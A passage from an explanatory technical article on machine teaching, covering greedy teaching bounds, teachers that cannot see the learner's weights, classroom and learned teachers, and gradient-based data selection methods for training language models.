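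Progress now depends on a sequence, so they measure diminishing returns with two numbers. The first, γ, is the smallest ratio between a card's gain now and its gain at any later point. The second, ω, measures how much less the cards already shown are worth once other cards join them. The greedy teacher then achieves at least

(1/ω)(1 − e^(−γω))

of the best possible result. If both numbers are 1, this is the familiar 63 per cent. If γ falls to 0.5, it is 39 per cent. Forgetting can lower γ, because a card may add little straight after its last showing and more once the learner has begun to forget it.

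Calculating γ and ω is generally as hard as finding the best schedule. Hunziker and colleagues make more progress by using a model in which recall halves after a certain number of steps, and each showing multiplies this half-life by 2^a. They prove that greedy teaching does well if a is large enough. One requirement is a ≥ log T for a session of T steps, which means the theorem covers learners who barely forget. If the logarithm is in base 2, like the half-life, a single showing must give a half-life at least as long as the session.

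The greedy teacher also worked in simulations outside this range. In sessions of 40 to 80 steps, half of the concepts had a half-life of eight steps after one correct answer, or about three steps after a wrong one. The greedy teacher beat choosing cards at random, showing them in a fixed rotation, and always showing the concept with the lowest recall.

| Average gain in the user studies | Greedy | Lowest recall | Fixed rotation | Random |
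|---|---|---|---|---|
| German words | 0.572 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.467 |
| Animal species | 0.475 | 0.411 | 0.390 | 0.251 |

Greedy's lead over the lowest-recall rule was significant for animals (p = 0.002) but not quite for German (p = 0.065). Its lead over the other two rules was significant in both studies. These comparisons are with simple rules, so they don't show how close greedy came to the best schedule.

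### Why gradient learners are different

A gradient learner does not work by eliminating hypotheses, and later examples can reverse its progress. In the single-weight case from the first section, an example labelled 0 undid half the effect of one labelled 1. Hunziker and colleagues note that new material from a different domain can severely disrupt what a neural network has already learned.

An example can become more useful after others have been shown, even when every label agrees with the target. Take the earlier learner at (0, 1) with target (1, 0), squared error and η = 0.5. The input (0.707, 0.707) is at right angles to the gap between learner and target, so showing it first does not move the learner. If the teacher first shows (1, 0), the learner moves to (0.5, 1), and the same input then cuts the squared distance by 0.094. Because its gain rises from zero, γ is zero and the bound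 for forgetful learners gives no guarantee.

The set version of submodularity doesn't apply when the order of the examples changes the learned weights, because f(S) then has no single value.

An exception is when all inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the labels agree with the target, and η is below 1. Each example then shrinks only its own part of the gap between the learner and the target, and repeating an example brings smaller gains each time. The greedy teacher therefore gets the learner as close to the target as any teacher could with the same pool and number of examples.

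*Learning to Read through Machine Teaching* constructs training sequences for a small network that learns to pronounce English words. Each sequence has 10,000 places, with up to 1,000 words to choose from for each. The method searches for two probability distributions over words, one for the start of training and one for the end, instead of choosing words one at a time. It then draws each word from a mixture that shifts steadily from the first distribution to the second.

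### When the learner asks the questions

A teacher may also have no control over the inputs. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019) studies learners that choose their own questions, so the teacher can only choose the answers. The main learner is a multi-armed bandit, which repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, trying to maximize its total reward. A naive teacher truthfully reports the reward, 0 or 1, while a planning teacher considers what the learner will ask next and may give a false answer.

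In one example, ten arms are arranged in a row, and the rewards have one peak on the left and a higher one on the right. The learner first tries arm 6, which gives a reward only 6 per cent of the time, so a naive teacher will almost certainly answer 0. The planning teacher answers 1, because this makes the learner more likely to try an arm near the higher peak next.

Each of 100 simulations used 100 words as arms, a hidden target word and 30 questions. Words similar to the target were more likely to pay a reward. The learner collected markedly more reward with a teacher that planned one step ahead than with a naive one, and more still when it also interpreted the answers as coming from a planning teacher. A learner built for a planning teacher did much worse when the answers were simply truthful. A learner that allowed for both kinds of teacher did about as well as one given the correct kind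 in advance.

Planning one step ahead is still greedy, since the teacher considers only the next question, so these results show the disadvantage of always answering truthfully. The evidence that greed itself hurts performance comes from another comparison, in which planning three or four steps ahead worked clearly better than planning one. In that comparison, the learner's model of the teacher also changed to match the longer planning, so the teacher's longer planning may not explain all of the improvement.

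False answers also helped a logistic regression model that queried the labels it predicted with the least confidence in a pool of 2,000 wines. With a teacher that looked one step ahead, the model needed only about 20 labels to come close to the accuracy of one trained on the whole pool. The teacher had access to all 2,000 correct labels.

In the user study, ten students and researchers answered up to 15 yes-or-no questions for each of 20 target words. A learner that allowed for planned answers collected more reward than one that took every answer at face value, a difference that was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). People supplied the answers in both conditions, so the study compares two ways of interpreting a teacher's answers and doesn't test whether planned answers work better than truthful ones.

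## What if the teacher cannot see inside the learner?

The greedy rule uses the learner's current weights, which many teachers cannot read. A program on someone else's server may return only its predictions, and a human student can only answer questions. The teacher then has to work from those predictions or answers, or from a rough model of the learner.

### Scoring examples from predictions alone

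The greedy score has two terms, and only usefulness, T2 = (w − w*)·g, requires the weights themselves. Difficulty, T1, is the squared slope of the loss times the squared length of the input, and the slope depends only on the label and the learner's prediction. The surrogate teacher, one of the two less informed teachers that Liu and colleagues describe, therefore keeps T1 and replaces T2. A convex loss never dips below its tangent lines, which gives

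(w − w*)·g ≥ ℓ(w·x, y) − ℓ(w*·x, y)

where ℓ is the loss. The right side is how much worse the learner does on the example than the target model does, and it takes one prediction from each to compute. The surrogate teacher shows the example with the lowest value of

η²T1 − 2η[ℓ(w·x, y) − ℓ(w*·x, y)]

This value is never below the true score, so if the value is negative, the example will bring the learner closer to the target.

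For squared error with correct labels, the bound is half of T2. If all inputs have the same length and η‖x‖² is below 1, the surrogate teacher then picks the same example as the omniscient one.

The bound can be much looser for a support vector machine. Its loss is 1 − m, where m = y(w·x) is the margin, until m reaches 1, and zero after that. If the learner has a margin of 0.5 on each of two examples, and the target has margins of 1 and 5, the examples' true usefulness is 0.5 and 4.5. But the target's loss is zero on both, so the bound is 0.5 for both and the surrogate teacher can't tell them apart. Liu and colleagues found that this teacher did poorly on a support vector machine when teacher and learner used different features, and suspect a loose bound was the cause.

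Their imitation teacher instead trains its own copy v of the learner. After each answer w·x, it updates the copy by

v ← v − η_v(v·x − w·x)x

where η_v is the copy's learning rate. This is the least-squares update from the first section, with the learner's answer as the label. The teacher then uses v in place of w to judge usefulness. Each answer corrects the copy only along the direction of x, and the learner keeps moving in the meantime, so the copy is always somewhat out of date.

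The theorems of Liu and colleagues cover the omniscient teacher, while the evidence for the surrogate and imitation teachers comes from experiments. When the teacher and learner used different features, the imitation teacher sped up learning in all three linear models they tried and was more stable than the surrogate teacher. On MNIST digits, it was almost as fast as the omniscient teacher. They also used the last layers of two deeper image networks as targets for the last layer of their six-layer network. Teaching still sped up learning, even though the features of these networks need not correspond one to one.

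### Asking questions before teaching

The active teacher in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* asks the learner questions, works out its state from the answers, and then teaches greedily. The questions don't train the learner. The theory assumes that an unknown one-to-one linear mapping turns the teacher's features into the learner's.

Instead of recovering w in the learner's features, the teacher looks for weights v in its own features that would give the same predictions. The paper calls this model the virtual learner. Suppose there are two features and the learner returns probabilities, giving 0.73 for the input (1, 0) and 0.5 for (1, 1). Undoing the logistic function turns these into v·(1, 0) = 1 and v·(1, 1) = 0, so v = (1, −1). With m features, the teacher needs to query the learner on m linearly independent inputs.

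Some learners return less than the exact prediction. If negative predictions come back as zero, the teacher asks about both x and −x, because one of the two answers will reveal the value. If the learner returns only a label, the teacher cannot find the length of v by asking questions, because doubling all the weights leaves every label the same. The teacher must already know that length, and even then can only approximate v, using active learning.

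| The learner returns | Questions per estimate | log(1/ε) rate with synthesis or combination | log(1/ε) rate with a rescalable pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction or probability | m | Yes | Yes |
| A prediction, with negatives cut to zero | 2m | Yes | Yes |
| A label only, with the length of v known | about m² log(1/ε) | Yes | Not proved |

The rate in the table refers to teaching examples and holds only if the omniscient teacher could achieve it with the same loss and examples. For the bottom right entry, active learning can't estimate the learner accurately enough from a restricted pool, and the paper leaves open whether another method could.

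The number of questions depends on the mapping. If it preserves lengths and angles, one round of questions at the start is enough, because the teacher can then update the virtual learner without asking again. Otherwise the teacher has to question the learner before each example. It can reuse the same questions, and for exact answers the paper counts each question only once, which gives a total proportional to m, but the learner still has to answer them every time. With 24 features and 460 teaching examples, the teacher needs 24 different questions but 11,040 answers.

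A mapping that stretches some directions more than others also slows teaching, because an example that points straight at the target in the teacher's features may not do so in the learner's. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the mapping changes an input's squared length. At best, the proof guarantees that each example reduces the squared distance to the target by a fraction 1/κ², which is 1% when κ = 10.

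A teacher that doesn't know the learning rate can estimate it by estimating the learner's weights before and after showing one random example, then dividing the change in weights by the gradient.

In the experiments, the active teacher chose teaching examples from an ordinary pool but could construct any question. On artificial data with 50 features, it matched the omniscient teacher after its initial questions if the learner returned predictions or probabilities. When the learner returned only labels, the active teacher was slightly slower than the omniscient teacher but still much faster than random examples. In distinguishing handwritten 7s from 9s using 24 features, again with only labels, it did slightly better than the omniscient teacher at first but worse later, as its estimation errors began to matter.

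However, the plots for label-only learners don't count the questions the teacher asks. The bound on questions for a single estimate grows with m², which is 576 for 24 features, and the teacher made a new estimate before every example. If answering a question takes the learner as long as studying an example, random teaching may well be faster overall.

*Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022) considers a learner whose model type is unknown to the teacher. The teacher chooses queries according to how strongly the learner's predictions can disagree with the teacher's, and limits how far the learner moves in each update.

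### One teacher for a whole class

A teacher with many learners may have to show them all the same examples. In *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2019), N learners fit a least-squares model by gradient descent, each with its own starting weights and learning rate. The teacher knows all these weights and rates and constructs correctly labelled examples.

 Write d_j for learner j's gap to the target. An input of length γ in direction u reduces that learner's squared gap by

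α_j(d_j·u)²,  with α_j = η_jγ²(2 − η_jγ²)

The teacher picks the direction with the largest average reduction, which is the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the gaps. If the gaps span k dimensions, k perpendicular directions together account for all of their length, so the best direction must achieve at least 1/k of the total. Each example therefore cuts the average squared gap by at least a fraction α/k, where α is the smallest α_j. Teaching all the learners together then takes a number of examples proportional to k log(1/ε), where k is at most the number of learners or the number of features, whichever is smaller. Teaching each learner separately would take a total proportional to N log(1/ε).

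Differences in learning rate make a shared lesson less efficient. The input must be short enough that the fastest learner doesn't overshoot, so slow learners make little progress. With rates from 0.05 to 0.25 and inputs of length 2, α_j is 1 for the fastest learner and 0.36 for the slowest. Yeo and colleagues suggest splitting the class so that the highest rate in each group is at most double the lowest, which takes three groups in this example. Another option is to group learners by what they already know.

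Splitting a class gives the teacher more lessons to prepare but can shorten each learner's lesson. In simulations with 300 learners, one shared lesson was best when the learners were similar and the teacher's effort mattered most. Individual lessons were best when only the learners' time mattered, and splitting the class into groups was best between these extremes. When learning rates differed widely, splitting reduced even the teacher's total effort.

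Another simulation used 60 learners whose starting weights came from the mistakes of real crowd workers sorting butterflies from moths. The first image shown to the whole class was a tiger moth, which suited learners who mistook tiger moths for butterflies, but those who mistook butterflies for moths would have gained more from seeing a butterfly. Splitting the class by type of mistake required only a few more examples from the teacher and considerably reduced the number each learner had to see.

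### Learners that teach one another

Sometimes nobody has the correct labels. Yang and Baba (2020), in *Iterative Machine Teaching Without Teachers*, estimate both the target and the learners from exam answers. They assume that each learner's weights are the target's weights plus random noise. They fit the target and the learner models to the answers while keeping the learners close to the target. The resulting target estimate is the average of the estimated learners, shrunk slightly towards zero. The method uses this estimate to label the examples and then picks one for each learner by the greedy rule.

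In simulations with groups of ten learners, this method helped the weakest learners most, especially in groups that also had able ones. On a wine-quality task, it made the best learners worse in one set of groups because some of the estimated labels were wrong. (The paper describes its groups by a parameter λ. Its formula implies that a small λ means weak, scattered learners, but the learners' starting scores show the opposite.) Giving an exam of 100 questions every 100 rounds worked about as well as giving one every round, and requires each learner to answer only one question per example on average.

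Averaging cancels mistakes that differ from learner to learner. But if most of the class shares a mistake, the average contains it, and the method will teach it to the rest.

### Teachers that learn to teach

For a neural network, finding a target model usually means training the network first. *Learning to Teach* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by training the teacher. The learner receives examples in small random batches, and the teacher decides which examples in each batch to keep, using features that summarise the batch and the learner's current state.

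The teacher gets one reward at the end of each training run:

−log(t/T′)

where t is the number of batches the learner took to reach a chosen accuracy on held-out data, and T′ is the maximum allowed. Halving the time always adds 0.69 to the reward. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, then makes the choices from successful runs more likely.

Unlike the greedy rule, this teacher needs no target model, and its reward covers the whole run instead of just the next step. However, it lacks the greedy rule's guarantees and can only filter the examples that arrive. Fan and colleagues report almost the same accuracy with much less data and fewer updates, for several kinds of network on image and text tasks.

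Training the teacher takes a lot of computation because every reward requires a complete training run of a learner. If the teacher needs 50 runs and then halves the computation for each later one, it has to teach 100 more learners of the same size to make up for its own training. A teacher that transfers from small learners to large ones can save computation sooner. Fan and colleagues trained one on a simple network with MNIST digits and then used it to teach a much deeper network on CIFAR-10 photographs. They describe the result as satisfactory with roughly half of the training data. Using half the data doesn't halve the computation, since the teacher also has to assess the examples it rejects.

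*Learning Data Teaching Strategies Via Knowledge Tracing* (2021) also uses reinforcement learning to adapt the choice of data to the learner's performance.

A teacher can get more information from each run by differentiating through the learner's updates. In a simple case, the teacher puts a weight a on an example, so the learner moves from w to w′ = w − ηag. If L is the loss on held-out data, then

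dL/da = −η∇L(w′)·g

The teacher should raise the weight of examples whose gradient aligns with the held-out gradient. This alignment is the usefulness term with ∇L in place of the unknown gap w − w*. The method needs choices that can vary smoothly, such as weights, rather than all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to keep an example. It also needs full access to the learner's update rule, and a long chain of updates takes a lot of memory.

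*Learning to Teach with Dynamic Loss Functions* (2018) uses gradients to train a teacher that changes the learner's loss function during training, but not its examples. According to *L2T-DLN* (2023), much of the later work also adjusts the loss, usually with a small network that treats each adjustment as a separate task. The 2023 paper also describes a later data teacher that uses the learner's internal features to weight training examples, which wouldn't be possible with a black-box learner.

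### How wrong can the teacher be?

For a least-squares learner with correct labels, an input of length 1 at an angle θ to the gap reduces the squared gap by a share of η(2 − η)cos²θ. With m features, cos²θ averages 1/m over random directions. A teacher who can construct any input therefore beats the average random example as long as cos²θ is above 1/m. The teacher's direction can be off by up to 45 degrees with 2 features, 78 degrees with 24 and 84 degrees with 100.

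An error that is harmless at first can become serious as the gap shrinks. Suppose η = 0.01 and the true gap is (1, 0.2), but the teacher believes it is (1, 0) and never checks. It shows the input (1, 0) every time, which shrinks the first component of the gap and leaves the second unchanged. The error in direction starts at 11 degrees and reaches 45 after about 160 examples. From then on, each example reduces the gap less than a random one would on average. After about 320 examples, a randomly taught learner is typically closer to the target than this teacher's learner, which never gets closer than 0.2.

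The active teacher's proof avoids this by requiring the estimation error to stay below a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If the error shrinks only as 1/t² after t rounds, the paper's bound is about 1/ε² teaching examples, no better than the usual rate for random examples.

The same paper simulated forgetting by adding random noise to the learner's weights after every update. A teacher that knew only the starting weights lost much of its advantage on the task with 7s and 9s. According to the paper, such a teacher may do no better than random examples, or even worse. The active teacher kept its advantage because the learner's answers to its questions reflected the noise.

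Yeo and colleagues prove that a teacher can still teach a class using noisy estimates of the learners' weights, but the proof allows only tiny errors. With 25 features, equal learning rates, weights of length at most 1 and a goal of 0.1 for the average squared gap, the proof requires each estimate to be within 0.001 of the truth. In their simulations, noise slowed the class down, but shared lessons still needed far fewer examples in total than individual lessons without noise. They also prove that teaching converges on average when learning rates vary randomly around known values.

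A consistently wrong estimate of the learning rate is more dangerous. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose hypotheses lose weight as in the crowd-worker model, except that each mistake multiplies the weight by the same factor, 1 − r. Here r acts as the learning rate. If the teacher's estimates of the starting weights are all within 20 per cent of the true values, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher intended. But for any fixed error in the teacher's estimate of r, there are tasks on which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time, no better than guessing between two labels.

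For example, suppose a teacher wants to cut a wrong hypothesis to a thousandth of its weight and believes that r is 0.5. The teacher will stop after 10 contradicting examples. If r is actually 0.1, the hypothesis will still have 35 per cent of its weight, and the teacher should have shown 66 examples. Devidze and colleagues found that stopping at the wrong time caused more of the failures in their experiments than choosing the wrong examples. They suggest that the teacher test the learner during the lesson and stop only when its measured progress is good enough.

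## Does choosing the sequence speed up neural networks and language models?

Choosing which examples a neural network trains on can speed up its training, although the speedup is smaller once the time spent choosing is counted. There is much less evidence that the order of the examples helps by itself.

### What breaks in a large network

Computing the greedy score requires the target weights w*. For a neural network, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, finding w* usually means training the network first, so the greedy sequence comes too late to speed up that training.

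Even a known w* would be a misleading target, because different weights can give the same predictions. Take a two-layer network with one weight per layer, a and b, which predicts abx. If the right answer is always x, the weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both perfect. A teacher targeting the first pair would still try to move a learner that already had the second, because the two are 2.1 apart. The learner would get worse on the way, since the halfway point, (1.25, 1.25), predicts 1.56x. The loss is therefore not convex, and the convergence guarantees for greedy teaching no longer apply.

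Large networks also learn from batches of examples. A teacher that picks 64 of 128 candidate examples for a batch has about 2 × 10³⁷ possible choices at a single step.

Finally, their optimisers have memory. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. It updates each weight using the first average, divided by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. The effect of an example therefore depends on the examples that came before it, even if the weights are the same.

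### Replacing distance with held-out loss

The usual solution is to measure progress on held-out data, which are examples of the task that the learner doesn't train on. Write L(w) for the loss on these data. If the learner takes a step of −ηg on some training example, a Taylor expansion gives

L(w − ηg) ≈ L(w) − η∇L(w)·g + ½η² g·Hg

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of L and describes how the slopes of L change as the weights move. The old greedy score is a special case. If L(w) is ½‖w − w*‖², then ∇L is the gap d, H is the identity matrix, and the predicted change is exactly half of η²T1 − 2ηT2.

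When η is small, the last term matters little, leaving the alignment score, η∇L(w)·g. This is essentially the quantity a teacher gets by differentiating through one of the learner's updates. It requires neither target weights nor a convex loss, but the approximation only holds for one small step.

Examples in the same batch can also duplicate one another's work. Let G be the sum of the gradients of the examples already chosen. The gain from adding another example with gradient g is then about

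ηg·∇L(w) − η²g·HG

The second term lowers the score of an example that repeats what the batch already does. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the identity matrix.

A learner with two weights shows what this can change. It starts at (0, 0), uses squared error and has learning rate η = 0.6. The held-out data consist of two examples with input (1, 0) and one with input (0, 1), all labelled 1. Their total loss is 1.5 and its gradient is (−2, −1). The candidates for training are A, with input (1, 0); a copy of A; and B, with input (0, 1). All three are labelled 1.

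A and B are equally good by distance to the target (1, 1), but A has an alignment score of 1.2 and B has 0.6, because the held-out data depend more on the first weight. The teacher therefore takes A and then has to fill the second place in the batch.

| | Copy of A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment alone | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Corrected, with H replaced by the identity | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Corrected, with the true H | 0.48 | 0.6 |
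| Held-out loss after training on A and this example | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Only the true H leads to the better batch. The learning rate η is unusually large here to make the correction visible. When η is small, the correction hardly matters unless the gradients are large.

Adam can change the ranking as well. Suppose recent gradients for the first weight have been four times as large as those for the second. Adam then divides the first entry of the update by four times as much as the second, so the alignment of A with the held-out gradient falls from 2 to 0.5, while that of B stays at 1. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) builds this rescaling into the score. It holds the optimiser's averages fixed while comparing candidates, so the part of the update that comes from earlier examples is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking. The score still leaves out how an example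 affects later updates through these averages.

### Greedy selection at every step

GREATS draws a batch, greedily keeps half of it using the corrected score, and trains on that half. Computing a separate gradient for every candidate would be very slow, but the score only requires dot products between gradients. In a simple layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal at its output. The dot product of two such gradients equals the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes two sums of 1,000 terms instead of one sum of a million.

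Training processed 71.3 examples a second with this shortcut and 4.2 without it, compared with 76.2 for ordinary training. The learner still has to run a forward and backward pass on every candidate, so discarding half of the batch does not halve the computation.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested GREATS mainly on fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained language model to a task. They used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and held-out sets of 5 to 16 examples. On nine subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-2-7B averaged 54.2 per cent with GREATS and 50.4 per cent with ordinary training on whole batches. On a question-answering test in several languages, GREATS raised Mistral-7B's score only from 54.3 to 55.0.

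With just two held-out examples, GREATS trained a model to predict the MMLU test text better than ordinary training did. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that MMLU questions have an unusual format and that GREATS selects training examples that help the model learn it. Learning the format is useful if the format matters, but it doesn't mean the model learns the subject faster.

They also tried pretraining a small GPT-2 model, which means training it on a large body of general text. The improvement was marginal. The held-out text came from the same source as the training text, so it gave the teacher little information about which training text to choose.

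Wang, Ouyang and colleagues search the training corpus for documents similar to the validation questions of ten benchmarks, and use the gradient on these documents as the held-out gradient. OPUS then picks examples at random, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance. A small held-out batch gives a noisy gradient, so always taking the top scorers would fit the noise. To save time, OPUS scores each candidate on only its first 512 tokens (words or parts of words), although the larger model trains on sequences of 6,144 tokens.

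They pretrained GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text. With the larger model and Muon, a newer optimiser, the average score on the ten benchmarks was 40.29 per cent with random selection and 41.75 per cent with OPUS. Guessing would score about 34 per cent, so both models are weak. Both methods used the same number of training tokens, but the comparison does not account for the 4.7 per cent more computation that OPUS needed to select them. OPUS also had information about the benchmarks, which random selection did not, so some of the gain may come from steering the model towards the test.

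The main claim for OPUS is an eightfold reduction in computation for the larger model. A small gain in accuracy can produce a ratio like that, because accuracy rises slowly with more training and the random baseline needs many extra tokens to catch up. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on scientific text, and half a billion selected tokens gave better results than the full 3 billion.

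### Does selection beat using the whole batch?

A learner that has computed gradients for a whole batch could train on all of it, so the whole batch is a better baseline than a random half. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared both baselines with several selection rules. Each rule kept 64 of 128 candidates at every step, and the scores are averages over four fine-tuning tasks covering general knowledge, science, arithmetic and programming.

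| Examples used in each update | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random half | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| Half with the highest loss | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| GREATS | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| OPUS | 54.9 | 69.2 |
| LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

GREATS beats training on a random half of the batch by about two points, but it beats training on the whole batch by only 0.4. Chen, Luo and colleagues propose LOOM themselves, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals, and an independent test would be more convincing. They report that LOOM makes each training step 5.4 per cent longer.

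LOOM scores each candidate example by comparing its gradient with the average gradient of the other candidates in the batch, so it doesn't need separate held-out data. Older methods include the candidate in that average. Its gradient is then partly compared with itself, which inflates the score, especially for examples with large, noisy gradients. When some examples were deliberately mislabelled, LOOM selected them at less than a fifth of the rate at which they occurred in the data.

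Chen, Luo and colleagues also work out when half of a batch can give a better update than all of it. In their model, each example's gradient is the true average gradient plus random noise, and its signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared length of the noise. Selecting the best half helps if the ordinary mean of this ratio over that half is more than twice its harmonic mean over the whole batch.

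For a batch of four with ratios 4, 4, 1 and 1, the result is 4/1.6 = 2.5, so the best two examples give a more accurate update than all four together. With ratios 2, 2, 1 and 1, the result is 1.5, so the learner should use the whole batch. On real fine-tuning batches, the measured values were between 2 and 6.

On single batches small enough to search exhaustively, greedy selection achieved at least 99.6 per cent of the best possible score. If it falls well short of the optimum in language models, the reason is probably that it ignores later steps, not that it chooses poorly within a batch.

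### Looking further ahead

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, use Pontryagin's conditions to score examples by their effect on later training. Their method, PDS, gives each example in the corpus a weight and tries to minimise the sum of the held-out losses over the whole run. Write p(t) for the co-state and H(t) for the Hessian of the training loss at step t. The equations are

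p(t) = ∇L(w(t)) + (I − ηH(t))p(t+1),  with p(T) = ∇L(w(T))

score of an example = sum over t of p(t+1)·g(t)

where I is the identity matrix and g(t) is the example's gradient at step t. With a single step, p is just the held-out gradient and the score is the greedy alignment. With more steps, p adds up later held-out gradients, and the factor I − ηH(t) accounts for what further training does to a change made now.

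This factor can matter a lot. Suppose η = 0.1 and an example moves the weights in a direction where the training loss has a curvature of 1. Each later training step shrinks the change by 10 per cent, so almost none of it is left after 100 steps. In a flatter direction, with a curvature of 0.01, about 90 per cent of the change remains after 100 steps. The greedy score is the same for both changes if they lower the held-out loss equally at first.

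Solving these equations for a large model would take more computation than training it. Gu and colleagues therefore solve them approximately for a model with 160 million parameters, over stretches of 100 steps starting from five points in its training. This gives scores for 160,000 pieces of text. They then train a second small model to predict these scores and use it to score the full corpus.

They used PDS to pick 50 billion tokens from a pool of 125 billion and pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on them. Compared with training on a random 50 billion tokens from the same pool, this raised average accuracy over nine tasks from 47.0 to 48.2 per cent for a model with 470 million parameters, and from 49.3 to 51.0 per cent for one with a billion. The held-out data were 1,030 general instructions and responses, which weren't part of the tests.

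For the largest model, the reported speed-up in training computation is twofold, excluding the computation used to select the text. Selection took about 11 per cent of the computation of a full training run. Including it reduces the speed-up to about 1.6 times for a single model. A laboratory that trains several models on the selected text needs to select it only once, so its speed-up would be closer to twofold.

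One of their tests compares a short view with a longer one directly.

| Data selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.2 |
| PDS, looking one step ahead | 44.6 |
| PDS, looking 100 steps ahead | 45.0 |

Planning one step ahead gives most of the gain. Planning 100 steps ahead adds 0.4 points, a difference small enough to need repeated runs to confirm. But 100 steps are only a thousandth of the full 100,000-step run, so this doesn't show what planning over the whole run could achieve.

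Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, take the whole training run into account. A metagradient measures how much the final result, such as the held-out loss, changes with a small change in a choice made before training, such as how often to include an example. Computing it requires working backwards through every update, but storing every intermediate state of the learner would take too much memory. Their algorithm stores a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. For 1,000 updates, it could store about 30 states and require as much computation as four training runs.

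To select data, the method starts with a random set and computes a metagradient for every example in the pool. It then adds or removes a copy of some examples, depending on the sign of each one's metagradient, and repeats the process with the new set.

They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on data selected from about 270,000 instruction examples. Training on the selected data instead of the full set raised accuracy from 41.2 to 42.5 per cent on MMLU and from 35.2 to 36.7 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks. The selection also showed signs of overfitting, because it was fitted to only a handful of target examples.

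The method did better on a benchmark for selecting image-caption pairs, where the training procedure is fixed and researchers compete only on the choice of data. Its gain over the previous best method was about as large as that method's gain over no filtering.

These comparisons measure the quality of the final model and leave out the compute needed to find the data. Ten rounds at four training runs each would take as much compute as 40 runs, so the method can't speed up a single run. It makes more sense for a dataset that many people will use, or for finding out how much better a selection could be.

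Engstrom and colleagues also found that metagradients of standard training procedures are often infinite or useless, because a small change in the data can have an erratic effect on the final model. They first had to adjust the training procedure, for example by using wider networks and scaling down their outputs, which slightly reduced accuracy. Unreliable metagradients are a problem for any method that tries to plan a long training run by following gradients.

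There is some evidence that short-sighted selection hurts later learning. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) studied a language model of about 8 billion parameters that learned general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety, one after the other. At each stage, the selection rule kept a quarter of the data.

| Selection rule | Score on the current stage | Early learning on the next stage | Forgetting |
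|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Gradient-based | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Long-horizon | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 |

The gradient-based rule did best on the current stage, but the model then learned the next stage more slowly and forgot more of the earlier ones. This is similar to greedy teaching on least squares, where fast early progress left the learner in a bad position later. But the rule favours examples with large gradients or gradients similar to those of the current batch, so it differs from choosing examples by their alignment with held-out data. The long-horizon rule also had a small sample of future tasks, which the other two rules lacked.

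### Teaching functions instead of weights

*Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) also avoids target weights, but does so by using a target function f*, which assigns the right answer to each input. The learner's state is its current function f, so two sets of weights that give the same predictions count as the same model.

To update a function directly, the learner needs a rule for how a correction at one input affects its answers elsewhere. A kernel K(x, x′) provides this by measuring how closely related two inputs are. For squared error and correct labels, one step is

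f ← f − η(f(x) − f*(x))K(x, ·)

where the dot stands for every input at which f changes. Using the measure of distance that goes with the kernel, the squared distance between f and f* changes by

−η(2 − ηK(x, x))(f(x) − f*(x))²

This is the formula for the least-squares learner in the section on greedy teaching, with K(x, x) in place of ‖x‖² and the error f(x) − f*(x) in place of d·x. If K(x, x) is the same for all inputs and η is small enough, the greedy teacher shows the input on which the learner is most wrong. The teacher needs the right answers and the learner's predictions, but no weights or gradients.

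Zhang and colleagues derive upper limits on the number of examples for a random and a greedy version of this teacher, and the greedy limit is much lower. These limits don't include the time the teacher must spend running the learner on every candidate to find the example with the largest error.

A neural network fits this description only approximately. A small training step on one input changes the prediction at another in proportion to the dot product of the prediction's gradients at the two inputs, so this dot product acts as the kernel. But the dot product changes as the network learns, so this relationship describes one small step rather than a whole training run.

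The rule also depends on correct labels. In ordinary text, a large error may come from a typing mistake or a sentence that nobody could predict. This may be why, in the comparison by Chen, Luo and colleagues, keeping the half of the batch with the highest loss did hardly better than keeping a random half.

### Does the order help by itself?

Selecting data can speed up training even if the order makes no difference. PDS gives each example one weight for the whole run, and the metagradient method shuffles its selected examples before training, so the gains from both come from which data they use. GREATS, OPUS and LOOM choose examples at every step, so their gains may also come partly from timing. One way to separate the effects of selection and timing is to train a second model on the same selected examples in random order, as Liu and colleagues did with linear learners.

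*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* gives indirect evidence that timing matters. Its method, ADAPT, keeps all the training examples but changes how strongly each one affects the learner during training. With the same computation, it did better than methods that fix the selection or the mixture in advance. Those methods may also measure quality differently, so timing is not the only possible explanation.

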